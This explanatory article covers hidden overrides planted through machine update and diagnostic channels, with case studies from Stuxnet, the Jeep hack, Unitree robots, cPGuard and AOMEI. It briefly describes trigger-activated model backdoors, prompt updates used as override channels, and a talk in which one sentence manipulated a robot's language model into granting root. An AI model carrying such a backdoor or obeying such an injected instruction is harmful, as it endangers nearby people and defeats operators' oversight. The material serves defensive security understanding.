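# Hidden override instructions planted through machine update and diagnostic channels

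## What does it mean to plant an override through a maintenance channel?

Robots, vehicles, industrial controllers and AI systems keep receiving new instructions after they leave the factory. Their makers send software updates, technicians plug in laptops, and support staff log in remotely. A person who controls one of these maintenance channels can use it to plant an override, an instruction that takes precedence over the rules the machine should follow, and the operator may never find out.

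An imaginary warehouse has forty wheeled robots that carry shelves. Each night, while charging, every robot contacts the manufacturer's server, downloads and installs any new software, and restarts. The route the software takes is the *update channel*. Each robot also has two *diagnostic channels*: a service port under a panel, and a remote connection that the manufacturer's support staff can open if the robot malfunctions. These robots and several thousand of the same model in other warehouses form a *fleet*, all running the same software and using the same channels.

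One of the robots' rules is to stop when a person comes within a metre. Suppose one night's download contains a few extra lines that switch this rule off from a certain date. The extra lines are an *implant*, because the operator doesn't know about them. The command to ignore people is an *override instruction*, and the date is its *trigger*. The next morning, the version number has gone up by one and the robots move shelves as they did the day before. If a manager tests a robot before the trigger date by standing in the aisle, it will still stop.

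### The channels, and why they reach so deep

The nightly download is only one way in.

| Channel | Ordinary purpose | What a person in control of it could change on the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Over-the-air update | Replacing software over a network, usually on a timer | Any program, on every robot that downloads the file |
| Service port | Testing and repair with a cable or plug-in tool | The low-level software of one robot, on the spot |
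| Remote support tunnel | Letting the maker's staff log in from a distance | Files and settings on one robot, or on each in turn |
| First-time set-up link | Giving a new robot its network password and owner account | Who counts as the owner |
| Configuration feed | Sending maps, speed limits and no-go zones | The limits themselves, with no change to any program |
| Model or prompt update | Replacing the robot's AI model, or the standing text instructions that the model receives | How the robot recognises a person, or which orders come first |

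ENISA's *Technical Advisory on Secure Update Mechanisms* (2026), a draft from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, counts configuration and models as updates, alongside firmware (the low-level software stored in a device's hardware). That seems right, though both are easy to underrate because few people think of a map as software. If the robot reads its speed limit from a settings file, a new file with a higher limit has the same effect as new code. An AI model can carry a *model backdoor*, behaviour that someone has trained or edited into it and that appears only when a trigger is present.

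These channels are worth attacking because of the privilege that comes with them. Ordinary programs on the robot run under restrictions. For example, the operating system prevents the program that sounds the warning beep from rewriting the motor controller. *Root privilege* is full control over the operating system, with none of those restrictions. Whoever has it can read or replace any file, including the security checks and the logs. An updater usually needs something close to this because it replaces the programs that everything else depends on. MITRE's *Modify Firmware* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, notes that malicious firmware may give an attacker root access because firmware is among the lowest layers of programming in a device.

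In a joint advisory, the American agencies CISA and NIST gave two main reasons why organisations are exposed to supply chain attacks. Many vendors' products require privileged access, and many need frequent communication with the vendor's own network (summarised in Security Affairs, *CISA, NIST published an advisory on supply chain attacks*). The warehouse robot has both properties and would be a worse product without them.

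The robots update at two in the morning, when nobody is watching, so that the shelves keep moving during the day. Policy also favors unattended updates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, calls for automatic security updates with user controls where appropriate, and ENISA recommends switching them on by default wherever feasible. The case for this is strong. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports a survey in which 45% of IT service management providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, while attackers can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within days, sometimes minutes. It also reports that some critical providers may have to move to autonomous patching because internal approval takes too long.

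An operator who drops the approval step fixes known vulnerabilities sooner but loses the one chance for a person to check the update. *Securing the Software Supply Chain Suppliers* (2023), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes the resulting dilemma, in which supply chain attacks undermine trust in the patching systems that protect against older attacks on unpatched machines.

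### Four parts of an implant

To plant the override in the warehouse, an attacker needs access to a channel, authority to change the machine, concealment, and a trigger.

Access and authority are easy to confuse. Someone on the warehouse Wi-Fi may have access to a robot, meaning they can send it files, but lack authority because the robot rejects any file the maker hasn't approved. An engineer who can approve files but can't deliver them has authority without access. Many design mistakes come from treating access as authority, as when a service port accepts any firmware from anyone with the right plug.

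Concealment means that the machine changes without the operator noticing. An attack can happen without concealment, but it is a different kind of attack. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid, according to MITRE, the hacking group Sandworm Team overwrote the firmware of communication gateways to leave systems disabled or beyond recovery. The attackers had access and authority, but the result was obvious, unlike that of an implant, which keeps the machine working.

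The trigger is the condition that activates the override. It can be a date, a radio message, or a particular image in front of a camera. Some implants act as soon as they are installed, so installation is the trigger. A delayed trigger helps conceal the override, because testers won't observe the behaviour unless their tests supply the trigger.

In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon define a backdoor as an intentional construct that compromises a system's expected security by opening up privileged functions or information. They divide it into an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state. On the robot, the input source is the clock, the trigger is the comparison with a date, and the payload is the code that disables the stopping rule. The privileged state, stretching their term a little, is the robot driving with no stopping rule in force. Their scheme describes the finished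 construct inside the machine, which suits an analyst with a copy of the software. Access and authority concern how the construct got there, which matters more to anyone trying to guard the channel.

They also define concealment precisely. They model a system as a set of states with transitions between them, with separate versions for the system as the developer sees it, as it actually is, and as the user expects it to be. A backdoor is at least partly present in the developer's version and the actual one, but missing from the user's. Finding it requires reconstructing the actual version by reverse-engineering the software, which is slow. *ROSA* (2025), a paper on finding backdoors by running programs on many generated inputs, notes that device firmware often comes without its source code and judges that automated detection had made no significant advance in more than seven years.

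### Flaws, accidents and disclosed control

A programmer's mistake can have the same effect as an implant. If the robot's stopping rule fails because someone mistyped a distance, a person in the aisle is in just as much danger. An implant is deliberate, but intent is hard to infer from code. In 2003 someone slipped a two-line change into a copy of the Linux operating system's source code. It looked like a permissions check, but it used an assignment where a comparison belonged, an error a programmer could also make by accident. As a result, it granted root privilege instead of testing for it.

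Thomas and Francillon distinguish deniable backdoors from intentional backdoors and accidental vulnerabilities. They report that manufacturers often explain their backdoors as accidents, leftover debugging functions, or a way to change settings without the user's explicit authorisation. In their view, many publicly identified backdoors are not deniable, and the manufacturers should answer for them. They sensibly leave aside social and political motives, though these are often what an operator most wants to know about.

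Most updates that go wrong are probably faulty, not malicious. ENISA cites the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a defective update to security software caused widespread crashes with no attacker involved. In autumn 2026, after a run of failures at cloud services, banks and airlines, Greece's national cybersecurity authority said that early information tied most of them to updates, upgrades and maintenance work rather than attacks, according to Debater's Greek report *Εθνική Αρχή Κυβερνοασφάλειας*. So when a fleet misbehaves the morning after an update, an accident is the better first guess, though an attacker could use that assumption as cover.

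Remote control that the maker has disclosed is not a hidden override. Suppose the robot's contract states that the maker can stop any robot remotely if the customer falls behind on payments. The maker has access, authority and a trigger, but has concealed nothing, so the operator can object, negotiate or buy another robot. How specific the disclosure must be is open to argument, but a clause saying that the maker "may update the software" hardly discloses a remote stop switch. Disclosure also doesn't prevent other people from using the maker's access. American law has required telecoms companies to build in access for the authorities since 1994, and in 2024 the US government found that China had been using that infrastructure to tap calls.

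### Who might do it

An outsider has to obtain both access and authority. The American advisory in Security Affairs says that attacks of this type usually require strong technical skill and long commitment, and so suit well-resourced groups. CISA's *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* reports that APT 41, a China-based group, routinely undermines software signing.

An insider at the maker can plant an override much more directly. *Static Detection of Application Backdoors*, a 2007 talk from the software-security company Veracode, observed that people with legitimate access to source code or to the distributed files often insert the backdoors, and that users then install them on systems the attacker could never have reached. The insider may not need to change the code. ENISA raises the misuse of internal access as a concern at most steps of an update, from the build to the final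 log.

The manufacturer itself could plant the override. Checking the update's origin doesn't help in this case, because the update does come from the manufacturer. A manufacturer can also ship an implant unknowingly. Thomas and Francillon mention manufacturers whose devices contained backdoors because a supplier's software did.

A service technician has access to the port, the right tools and a reason to be in the building. In one visit, a malicious technician can alter only the robots they service that day. An honest technician may also carry an infected laptop, in which case the attacker is in effect another machine. A robot, a charging station or a local update server could spread the override in the same way. MITRE's broader catalogue entry, *Modify Firmware*, lists removable media, remote services and the supply chain among the routes for malicious firmware.

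### Hashes, keys and signatures

Nearly every way for a robot to tell the maker's file from anyone else's starts with a *hash*, a short value of fixed length that a hash function computes from a file of any size. The common function SHA-256 always produces 256 bits. Changing one byte of the file changes the hash, and with a sound function, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

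Comparing hashes shows only whether two files match. If the robot downloads a file and its hash from the same server, an attacker who controls the server can replace both, so the robot also needs a way to check who vouched for the hash.

A *digital signature* does this with a pair of mathematically linked keys. The maker keeps the private key secret and builds the public key into every robot. To sign a file *m*, the maker computes its hash H(*m*) and combines it with the private key:

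*s* = Sign(private key, H(*m*))

The robot recomputes the hash from the file it received and runs Verify(public key, H(*m*), *s*), which returns true or false. Anyone can run this check, but for well-chosen schemes it is infeasible, as far as anyone knows, to produce an *s* that passes without having the private key.

ENISA illustrates this with a thermostat. The manufacturer writes and signs a small file of *update metadata*, which holds the new firmware's hash and size, the product model, the version, an expiry time and a counter. Because the metadata contains the firmware's hash, the signature covers the firmware as well. The thermostat checks all this against a public key that the manufacturer installed at the factory. That key, with the hardware protecting it, is the *root of trust*, the component whose correctness every later check assumes.

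The counter is needed because old firmware keeps its valid signature, even if it has a well-known vulnerability. Making a machine install such firmware is a *rollback attack*, and the thermostat blocks it by rejecting any update whose counter is lower than the one in its protected memory. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed these exact bytes, but it doesn't show that the bytes are harmless.

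### One update in seven steps

A draft ENISA document divides the life of an update into seven steps: build, publish, check, retrieve, verify, install and record. OpenSSF's *Updates from Europe* (2026), a bulletin from an open-source security foundation, gives 10 July 2026 as the end of the draft's public consultation, and no final version appears to have followed.

The maker's engineers first build the robot's new software from source code, package it and sign it. An attacker inside the build system can add the implant before signing, and every later check will then pass. This happened at the software company SolarWinds, where intruders in the build environment put malicious code into signed updates that went to customers. *Provenance*, a signed record of which source code and build system produced a file, addresses the build step.

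Next the maker publishes the package and its metadata to a server. Someone who controls the publishing system can swap files, alter the metadata, or hold back a security fix. Attackers targeted the release process of Trivy, a security scanner, and released tampered versions through channels that users trusted.

When the robot checks for updates, an attacker on the network path can redirect the request to another server, as happened to selected users of the text editor Notepad++. The attacker can also replay old metadata, so that the robot registers as up to date and keeps a flaw the maker has already fixed. A replay attack leaves no malicious file to find, because the robot installs nothing.

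Retrieval is the download of the update, often from a rented delivery network or a mirror. An attacker at this step substitutes another file for the one requested. ENISA gives the example of the computer maker ASUS, whose update service delivered malicious files to specific users in an attack that came to light in 2019. The agency's baseline design treats the delivery network as untrusted, and a substituted file should fail at the next step.

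That step is verification, and skipping one check can make the others useless. The thermostat in the draft checks the signing key, the signature, the hash, the counter and the product model, and aborts if any check fails. If the warehouse robot compares the hash but never checks who signed the metadata, an attacker only needs to supply a malicious update along with metadata that contains its hash. Notepad++ tightened its verification of installers after the hijacking.

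If all the checks pass, the robot installs the update. The thermostat writes the new firmware to a spare slot and switches over in a single step, so that a power cut cannot leave it with a partly installed system. Malicious code that gets this far often runs with elevated privileges, which it can use to copy itself somewhere the next update will not overwrite. *Secure boot*, a start-up process that blocks software without a valid signature, can stop these unsigned copies from loading, but not an implant that arrived inside the signed package.

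Last, the robot records the outcome and reports it to the operator. An implant with root privilege can delete the entry, suppress the alert or report a clean installation, so the operator's dashboard shows forty robots on the correct version. Because a log is poor evidence about the software that writes it, engineers developed *measured boot*, which records a hash of each piece of software as it loads, and *attestation*, a signed report of what a machine has loaded.

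## Which robots, vehicles and industrial machines have been shown to be open to this?

Security researchers have taken over robot dogs, humanoid robots, vacuum cleaners and a car through channels meant for set-up, support or repair. They nearly always owned the machines or had the owner's permission. The clear exception is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 that damaged equipment in a working plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

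| Machine | Channel | Design mistake | Demonstration or attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens controllers (Stuxnet, 2010) | Engineers' programming computers | Controllers ran any program that such a computer sent | Attack on a real plant |
| Jeep Cherokee (2015) | Mobile-phone link, then a firmware update inside the car | A service open to strangers, and no signature check | Demonstration |
| Unitree Go1 (2025) | Remote support tunnel | Undocumented access, with one key for many robots | Demonstration, though the maker speaks of hackers |
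| Unitree Go2, B2, G1 and H1 (UniPwn, 2025) | Wi-Fi set-up over Bluetooth | The same encryption key in every robot | Demonstration |
| Unitree G1 EDU (UniBLEed, 2026) | Wi-Fi set-up and the maker's cloud service | No check that the person asking for a key owned the robot | Demonstration |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 (2026) | Administration page | No login | Researchers' finding |
| Shark vacuums (2026) | Cloud command service | One vacuum's credentials worked on others | Demonstration |

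### Stuxnet and the normal readings

A programmable logic controller is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives motors and valves. Engineers write its program on a Windows computer with the manufacturer's software, send it to the controller, and can read it back to check it, so the connection is both an update channel and a diagnostic channel. Stuxnet's creators used this connection to reach Siemens controllers, almost certainly the ones running uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. They couldn't count on an internet connection there, so Stuxnet spread on USB sticks, over local networks and inside infected project files until it reached a computer that engineers used to program the controllers.

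The controllers ran whatever program such a computer sent, without checking who had written it. Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien of the security company Symantec analysed the code in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) and found that it acted only on controllers attached to a particular arrangement of motor drives. On a matching controller, it first let the drives run normally, then raised their frequency from about 1,064 hertz to 1,410. Weeks later it dropped the frequency to 2 hertz before restoring it. A short test on some other controller would not have triggered the code, which needed both the right hardware and enough elapsed time.

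Stuxnet also replaced the file that the Siemens software used to communicate with the controller. When an engineer read the program back, the replacement file left out the added code, so the engineer saw the original. It also kept the implant in place when the engineer sent a new program.

Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control, described an earlier version of the attack in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). That version first recorded 21 seconds of ordinary sensor values, then closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while playing the recording to the control room in a loop. The controller's legitimate program received the same recording, so any automatic protection that relied on those values would not have been triggered.

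An operator watching the screens and an engineer comparing the controller's program with the backup would have found nothing, however often they checked, because the screen readings and the program copy both passed through software that the attackers had altered. Detecting the attack would have required a check that bypassed this software, such as a vibration sensor with its own wiring and display, or a clean computer to read the program back. An implant deeper inside the controller could still send the clean computer a false copy of the program.

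The damage was physical, so it was harder to hide. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated in December 2010 that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Langner argues that the attackers wanted the failures to look like ordinary unreliability. That seems plausible, because engineers who knew the centrifuge design was fragile and saw normal readings would naturally suspect the centrifuges.

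Siemens released a tool to detect and remove Stuxnet in July 2010. Stuxnet was using a fixed password in Siemens's control software, but the company advised customers not to change it because doing so could disrupt their plants. Press reports attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it.

### The Jeep

In July 2015 two American security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee from a house about ten miles away. A journalist from the magazine *Wired*, who had agreed to the test, was driving it on a motorway near St. Louis. Miller and Valasek turned on the wipers and the radio, then cut the transmission so that the accelerator stopped working.

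Miller and Valasek explain the method in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015). The car's entertainment unit had a mobile-phone connection, and one of its internal services accepted commands without a password from any device on the same phone network. The unit couldn't send arbitrary commands to the brakes or steering, because a separate chip separated it from the car's control network. But it could install new firmware on that chip, which didn't check for a signature. They installed a version that passed their messages on to the control network.

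Some of the attacks that followed used the car's diagnostic functions. The researchers disabled the brakes by putting the brake controller into a mode intended for workshops, in which the driver's pedal had no effect. The controller accepted this only at low speed, and they could turn the steering wheel only in reverse, also at low speed. Checks inside the individual controllers imposed these limits, and those checks still worked after the attackers had got past everything else.

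Miller and Valasek had told the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, about the flaw months before the demonstration. After the *Wired* article, the company recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and the phone network, Sprint, blocked the traffic the attack depended on. Owners had to install the repair from a USB stick or visit a dealer. There is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw against an unwitting driver.

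### The tunnel in the Go1

The Go1 is a robot dog from Unitree Robotics, a Chinese company whose machines are cheap enough for universities and hobbyists. Two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, found a remote-access program on their own Go1s. The program, a commercial product named CloudSail, starts whenever the robot boots and opens a tunnel through the owner's router to the outside, according to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from AHA!, the hacker group that coordinated the disclosure. (A CVE number identifies a publicly known flaw.) Unitree's documentation didn't mention the program, and owners had no chance to accept or refuse it.

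The researchers recovered the management key that the tunnel required. According to CyberInsider's *Remote Access Backdoor Discovered in Chinese Robot Dog Unitree Go1*, the key let them list the connected devices with their network addresses, open a tunnel to a device, and reach the robot's web interface. If the owner had never changed the onboard computer's default password, an intruder could then log in and take full control. The robot would also give the intruder a foothold inside the owner's network, behind the firewall.

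Accounts of the flaw's severity differ. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* calls it critical and reports that anyone who found the web service could watch live camera feeds without logging in. AHA! says an attacker needs a valid key, and partly for that reason provisionally scores the flaw 6.1 out of 10, which counts as medium. AHA!'s account is more technical and probably more reliable. The two may also describe different stages of access, if opening the tunnel requires a key but the robot's own web page then requires no login.

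Unitree said that hackers had illegally obtained the management key from a third-party tunnel service. TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot* carries the company's statement, which responds to bloggers' claims about a backdoor and calls the problem a cybersecurity vulnerability. Axios quotes Unitree as saying that the hackers used the key to "modify data and programs within the user's machine with high-level permission." Taken literally, this means that someone altered customers' robots, but Makris and Finisterre told Axios that they had tested the flaw only on each other's devices. Unitree may have meant them, or it may have known of other intruders. No other victim has come forward publicly, so the case counts as a demonstration, though it remains unclear whether anyone else's robots were altered.

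The stolen key also doesn't explain why owners weren't told about the tunnel. Unitree said such services are common on robots and that its newer models have a more secure version. Makris told Axios he couldn't tell whether the company had intended surveillance or had simply done "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called the tunnel an intentional breach of national security, but the published findings don't establish intent. Intentional or not, it left owners with an open route to deep access that they didn't know about.

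The researchers first raised their suspicion with Unitree on Twitter in December 2023. They published in March 2025, and the company acted within days. AHA! dates a silent fix to 23 March, while GMT8 Press reports that, by Unitree's account, the company changed the key on 24 March and closed the whole tunnel service on 29 March. Changing the key left the program on every robot, where it would work again if Unitree issued a new key, so AHA! advised owners to disable the program themselves.

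### One key for every robot

Six months later Makris and Finisterre published a flaw they named UniPwn, in the setup step that connects a new robot to its owner's Wi-Fi. A phone app sends the robot the network name and password over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains the flaw.

The robot accepted only encrypted messages, but Unitree had built the same encryption key into every robot, so anyone who extracted it from one could send messages to all the others. To prove they were authorised, users only had to send a fixed word encrypted with that key. The robot then inserted the network name and password into a system command without checking them. An attacker could enter a command in place of the password, and the robot would run it with root privilege when it next tried to join the network.

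The mistake affected many models because Unitree's robots share much of their software. GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a vulnerability record, traces the firmware of all Unitree models to one codebase with two main branches, one for humanoids and one for robot dogs. It lists the Go2 and B2 dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected, including G1 firmware up to version 1.4.4 and Go2 firmware up to 1.1.8.

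The published proof of concept only rebooted a robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could instead add a program to the start-up routine that would steal data and block new firmware without the owner's knowledge. That would be a full implant, and blocking new firmware would also block any repair delivered that way. The researchers also called the flaw wormable, because an infected robot could infect others in Bluetooth range without human help. CISA's assessment in the GCVE record is more reserved. It rates the technical impact as total but the exploitation as proof of concept only, and it marks the flaw as not automatable.

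*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), a technical brief on the G1, covers the same flaw. It reports encryption keys that are identical across the fleet, as well as exposed connectors and test points on the robot's circuit boards. Its table comparing the G1 with the rest of the industry has a tick for "No Hardcoded Secrets", although the text describes such secrets. The tick looks like an error, because the text gives the detail and the CVE record independently confirms the wider flaw. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nevertheless judge the G1's security architecture the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot.

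The researchers first wrote to Unitree in May 2025. The company had stopped answering by July, so they published their findings on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree announced on LinkedIn that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Makris had also tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2, but got no reply.

It is unclear whether Unitree delivered the fix. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*, from September 2026, relays a report that independent researchers had documented no public firmware patch and that the flawed authentication design remained in production. However, the CVE record only covers versions up to 1.4.4, and research on later G1 firmware describes a separate key for each robot, which suggests Unitree had at least abandoned the single shared key. A published test of UniPwn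 on current firmware would show whether the attack still works.

### A second route into the G1

Olivier Laflamme researched later firmware, spending about three months on the G1 EDU, the version for research and education. He published two flaws on 27 August 2026 under the name UniBLEed. Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that he reproduced them on four robots, with firmware from 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. Both flaws give an attacker root privileges on the computer that controls the motors, camera and speakers.

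One attack requires a connection to the robot's own network. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes a chatbot service that accepts uploaded "knowledge" files and lets the sender choose where the robot stores them. Another service runs anything in a certain folder, on request, with root privilege. Neither service checks who sent the request, so an attacker can upload a program to that folder and then have the robot run it. The content channel can be used as an update channel because the chatbot service does not check a file's destination.

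The other flaw starts over Bluetooth, where the robot will give any nearby device an encrypted package containing its key. Only Unitree's cloud service can decrypt the package, but it did so for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking that the account owned the robot.

With the key, Laflamme could use the Wi-Fi set-up functions to force the robot onto a network he controlled. He then gained root privilege through a buffer overflow, a bug in which a program writes incoming data past the end of the space reserved for it. He also needed to know where the program sat in the robot's memory, which he learned through the chatbot flaw.

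Laflamme says an intruder could next alter the robot's AI models, tamper with its perception or switch off collision detection, among other things. Such changes could endanger people near the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). The list is his assessment of what root privilege allows, and the accounts of his work report no injuries and no attacks on anyone else's robot. He tested automatic spread between robots on two G1s in a single room.

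Unitree treated this report very differently from the previous one. It added the ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before publication, and paid Laflamme $5,000. He described the collaboration as close to ideal. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the cloud fix means an attacker now needs either an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), the entry in a Spanish government database, still describes an attack without pairing or credentials. That overstates what a stranger has been able to do since July, although a person who collected keys before then may still have them.

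The cloud fix closed the easy way in but left the faulty code on the robots. When Laflamme published, The Hacker News found no confirmed firmware version that repaired either flaw. Xakep reported a few days later that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems but had not said whether it had released them to customers. The only later news comes from a small outlet, Modern Robotics & A.I. Its *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), dated 4 December, cites Laflamme as saying that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, though he hadn't checked it himself. It makes sense for owners to install that version or a newer one, but the repair remains unverified.

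Other researchers have found further ways into Unitree's robots. Chaos Computer Club's *Skynet Starter Kit*, the listing for a 2025 conference talk, describes a demonstration in which a single spoken or typed sentence manipulated the robot's language model into giving root privilege. Combined with a flaw in the cloud management service, the attack reached any Unitree robot connected to the internet. According to NVD, the US vulnerability database, a flaw in the protection of firmware updates (CVE-2026-1442) also lets an unauthorised user alter an update that the robot will then trust.

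### Beyond Unitree

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot-security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable, which partly explains the company's prominence here. Machines that cost far more or are never sold on the open market may have the same flaws, with fewer people looking for them.

In December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that an attacker could exploit 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws over a network or from nearby, while only 8 required touching the hardware. Of the 255 flaws specific to robots, 167 needed neither a login nor any action by the user. The group found confirmed fixes for 127 of the 255, or about half, compared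 with 90% for the AI software. It judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety. These figures cover only what researchers chose to examine and publish, so they can't give the proportion of all robots at risk. The low rate of confirmed fixes is consistent with the case of Unitree, which had probably repaired a flaw in its firmware but left outsiders unable to confirm it.

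Outside Unitree, one case involves the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces and security teams use. Three Spanish researchers found that anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could open the administration page without a login, watch the cameras, steer the robot and trigger the emergency stop. They also found that an attacker on the local network could cut off the legitimate operator and prevent them from regaining control, though the operator would notice this override at once. The Spanish advisory recorded no fix.

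The flaw in Shark robot vacuums was in the maker's cloud service, and exploiting it required no radio attack. Each vacuum carried a digital certificate that identified it to the service. A researcher who uses the name tokay0 found that an attacker could use a certificate taken from one vacuum to send commands to others in the same cloud region, because the service checked that the sender was a Shark vacuum but not whether it was allowed to command another one. He bought two vacuums and used the first to control the second. On models with the necessary hardware, he could also get the live camera picture, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

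Over 24 hours he saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 of them gave the kind of reply associated with the command function. He didn't take over those machines, so the figure indicates possible exposure. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. SharkNinja, the maker, corrected the permissions on its cloud service, which didn't require owners to install anything. On 20 July 2026, tokay0 recorded the problem as fixed.

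## How does one altered update reach a whole fleet?

An altered update can reach a fleet through one central server that every machine updates from, as the warehouse robots do each night, or through an infected machine that passes it directly to others within reach. The best recent evidence about central servers comes from ordinary computers. Two attacks in 2026, on a security program for web servers and on a backup program for Windows, show how little time an attacker needs after taking control of the central server. There is much less evidence on robots infecting each other.

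### The cPGuard attack

cPGuard is a security program for Linux servers that host websites. Its maker, OPSSHIELD, puts new versions in a central store, and a small program on each customer's server, the agent, checks the store at intervals and installs whatever is new. The agent runs with root privilege, which is hard to avoid in a program that has to inspect and clean everybody's files.

On 1 November 2026 someone opened a customer account under a false identity, ordered a free trial of cPGuard and installed it to study how its agent communicates with OPSSHIELD's licensing system. An hour and a half later, the same person sent specially crafted requests to the company's billing portal, according to *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026). Within minutes they could run commands on the billing and licensing server, and they began copying the contact details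 and hashed passwords of about 7,900 customers. They also copied three of the company's cloud servers.

The attackers also had a key to the update store, though OPSSHIELD doesn't yet know how they got it. Between 02:04 and 02:09 UTC on 2 November, about ten hours after the first probe, they uploaded fake versions of cPGuard numbered 5.88.12 to 5.88.19. Over the next 70 minutes or slightly more, about 2,950 customer servers installed the fake update and ran it as root.

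The fake update was a short script. It collected password hashes, administrators' remote login keys, cloud storage keys, the main database password where it found one, and the administrator's command history, which can contain more passwords. It also left a hidden program that would let the attacker regain root privilege later.

The script sent the files it had collected to OPSSHIELD's own licensing server, where the attacker controlled an account and could retrieve them later. An administrator checking the outgoing traffic would have seen a server running cPGuard contact cPGuard's maker, as it normally does.

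OPSSHIELD's first public notice, *cPGuard security advisory* (2026), is hard to reconcile with the 70 minutes given in a later disclosure. It reports detection within 12 hours of the release and prints sample entries from an update log, in which a server installs five of the fake versions one after another. The entries span ten hours, from 02:46 to 12:46. OPSSHIELD may have made them up as an illustration, or the 70 minutes may cover only the servers in its later count. Until the company explains the difference, an administrator whose server first checked for updates several hours after the upload can't be sure that it escaped.

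The scale of the attack also took time to emerge. The Hacker News' *cPGuard Update Channel Hijacked to Backdoor Linux Servers and Collect Password Hashes* (2026) reported on 3 November that the attacker had taken 32 files, each tied to one customer server. That count included only files OPSSHIELD knew the attacker had retrieved. The company hadn't yet said how many servers had installed the update, so 32 may not have been the total number of victims.

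OPSSHIELD attributes the attack's speed to AI tools, which in its view let attackers read unfamiliar code and write custom tools in hours instead of weeks. That may be right, but ten hours is weak evidence for it, because a skilled intruder who had prepared could probably have worked as fast without AI.

### AOMEI Backupper, a few minutes at a time

The attackers who hijacked AOMEI Backupper kept each intrusion much shorter. Backupper is a Windows backup program from AOMEI Technology, which is registered in Hong Kong. Its background services regularly contact AOMEI's servers for updates and promotional pop-ups.

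Those servers held two settings files. One named a package to download and gave its checksum, a hash that the program used to check the download. The other told the pop-up service what to display and run. Backupper didn't authenticate either file (Santharam, Kumar D and Somasundaram, 2026, *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise*). The attackers changed the first file to name their own package and give its checksum, so the package passed the check. They changed the second to open a web page in an invisible 1×1-pixel window, and the page started the malicious program.

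The connection to AOMEI was encrypted, but encryption only protects a file on its way from the server, and these files were already malicious when they left it. Santharam and colleagues, who work at the software company ManageEngine, stress that the attack exploited no software defect and that the pop-up channel worked as AOMEI had designed it. The design was at fault, because AOMEI had built a route for advertisements that could also deliver and start programs, and had protected it with nothing stronger than a checksum.

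The attackers put the original files back after five to ten minutes. Google's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) dates the campaign to between April and July 2026 and says its investigators had never seen a supply chain attack with such short windows. Investigators have confirmed three windows, which The Hacker News' *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (2026) lists: ten minutes on 28 May, six on 16 July and five on 20 July. Copies of Backupper that checked for updates just before or after a window received genuine files.

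When a computer checked for updates during a window, the malicious program installed a backdoor, scheduled it to start every three hours, and deleted itself. The backdoor let the attackers run commands and send new code at any time, so they no longer needed AOMEI's server to reach that computer.

ManageEngine's security software first recorded the attack on 28 May, when it logged Backupper installing Radmin, a commercial remote-control program, on two computers. They belonged to unrelated organisations in different countries. The software was in audit mode on both, so it did not block the installation. One of the organisations raised the alarm on 7 June, and ManageEngine told AOMEI the same day.

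By then the malicious program had deleted itself, and a search for its hash on VirusTotal, a public service that collects suspicious files, found nothing. But the log had recorded which program started which, and from what folder. The malicious program had arrived through Backupper's normal routine for unpacking pop-ups and had run from a folder meant for web pages and images.

AOMEI first suggested that somebody had altered the files in transit. According to Help Net Security's *AOMEI Backupper servers hijacked for minutes at a time to push backdoor*, ManageEngine rejected this because both computers had downloaded the files from AOMEI's own addresses, over encrypted connections and through unrelated networks. An attacker in the middle would have had to break into both routes, while tampering at AOMEI's end explained both cases.

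The researchers requested the same files from AOMEI's servers and received only clean ones. They then found a matching copy of the malicious program on VirusTotal by searching for a product name it contained, and began to monitor the servers continuously. On 16 July they observed the servers sending the malicious version. Google and its subsidiary Mandiant observed another period of malicious downloads four days later.

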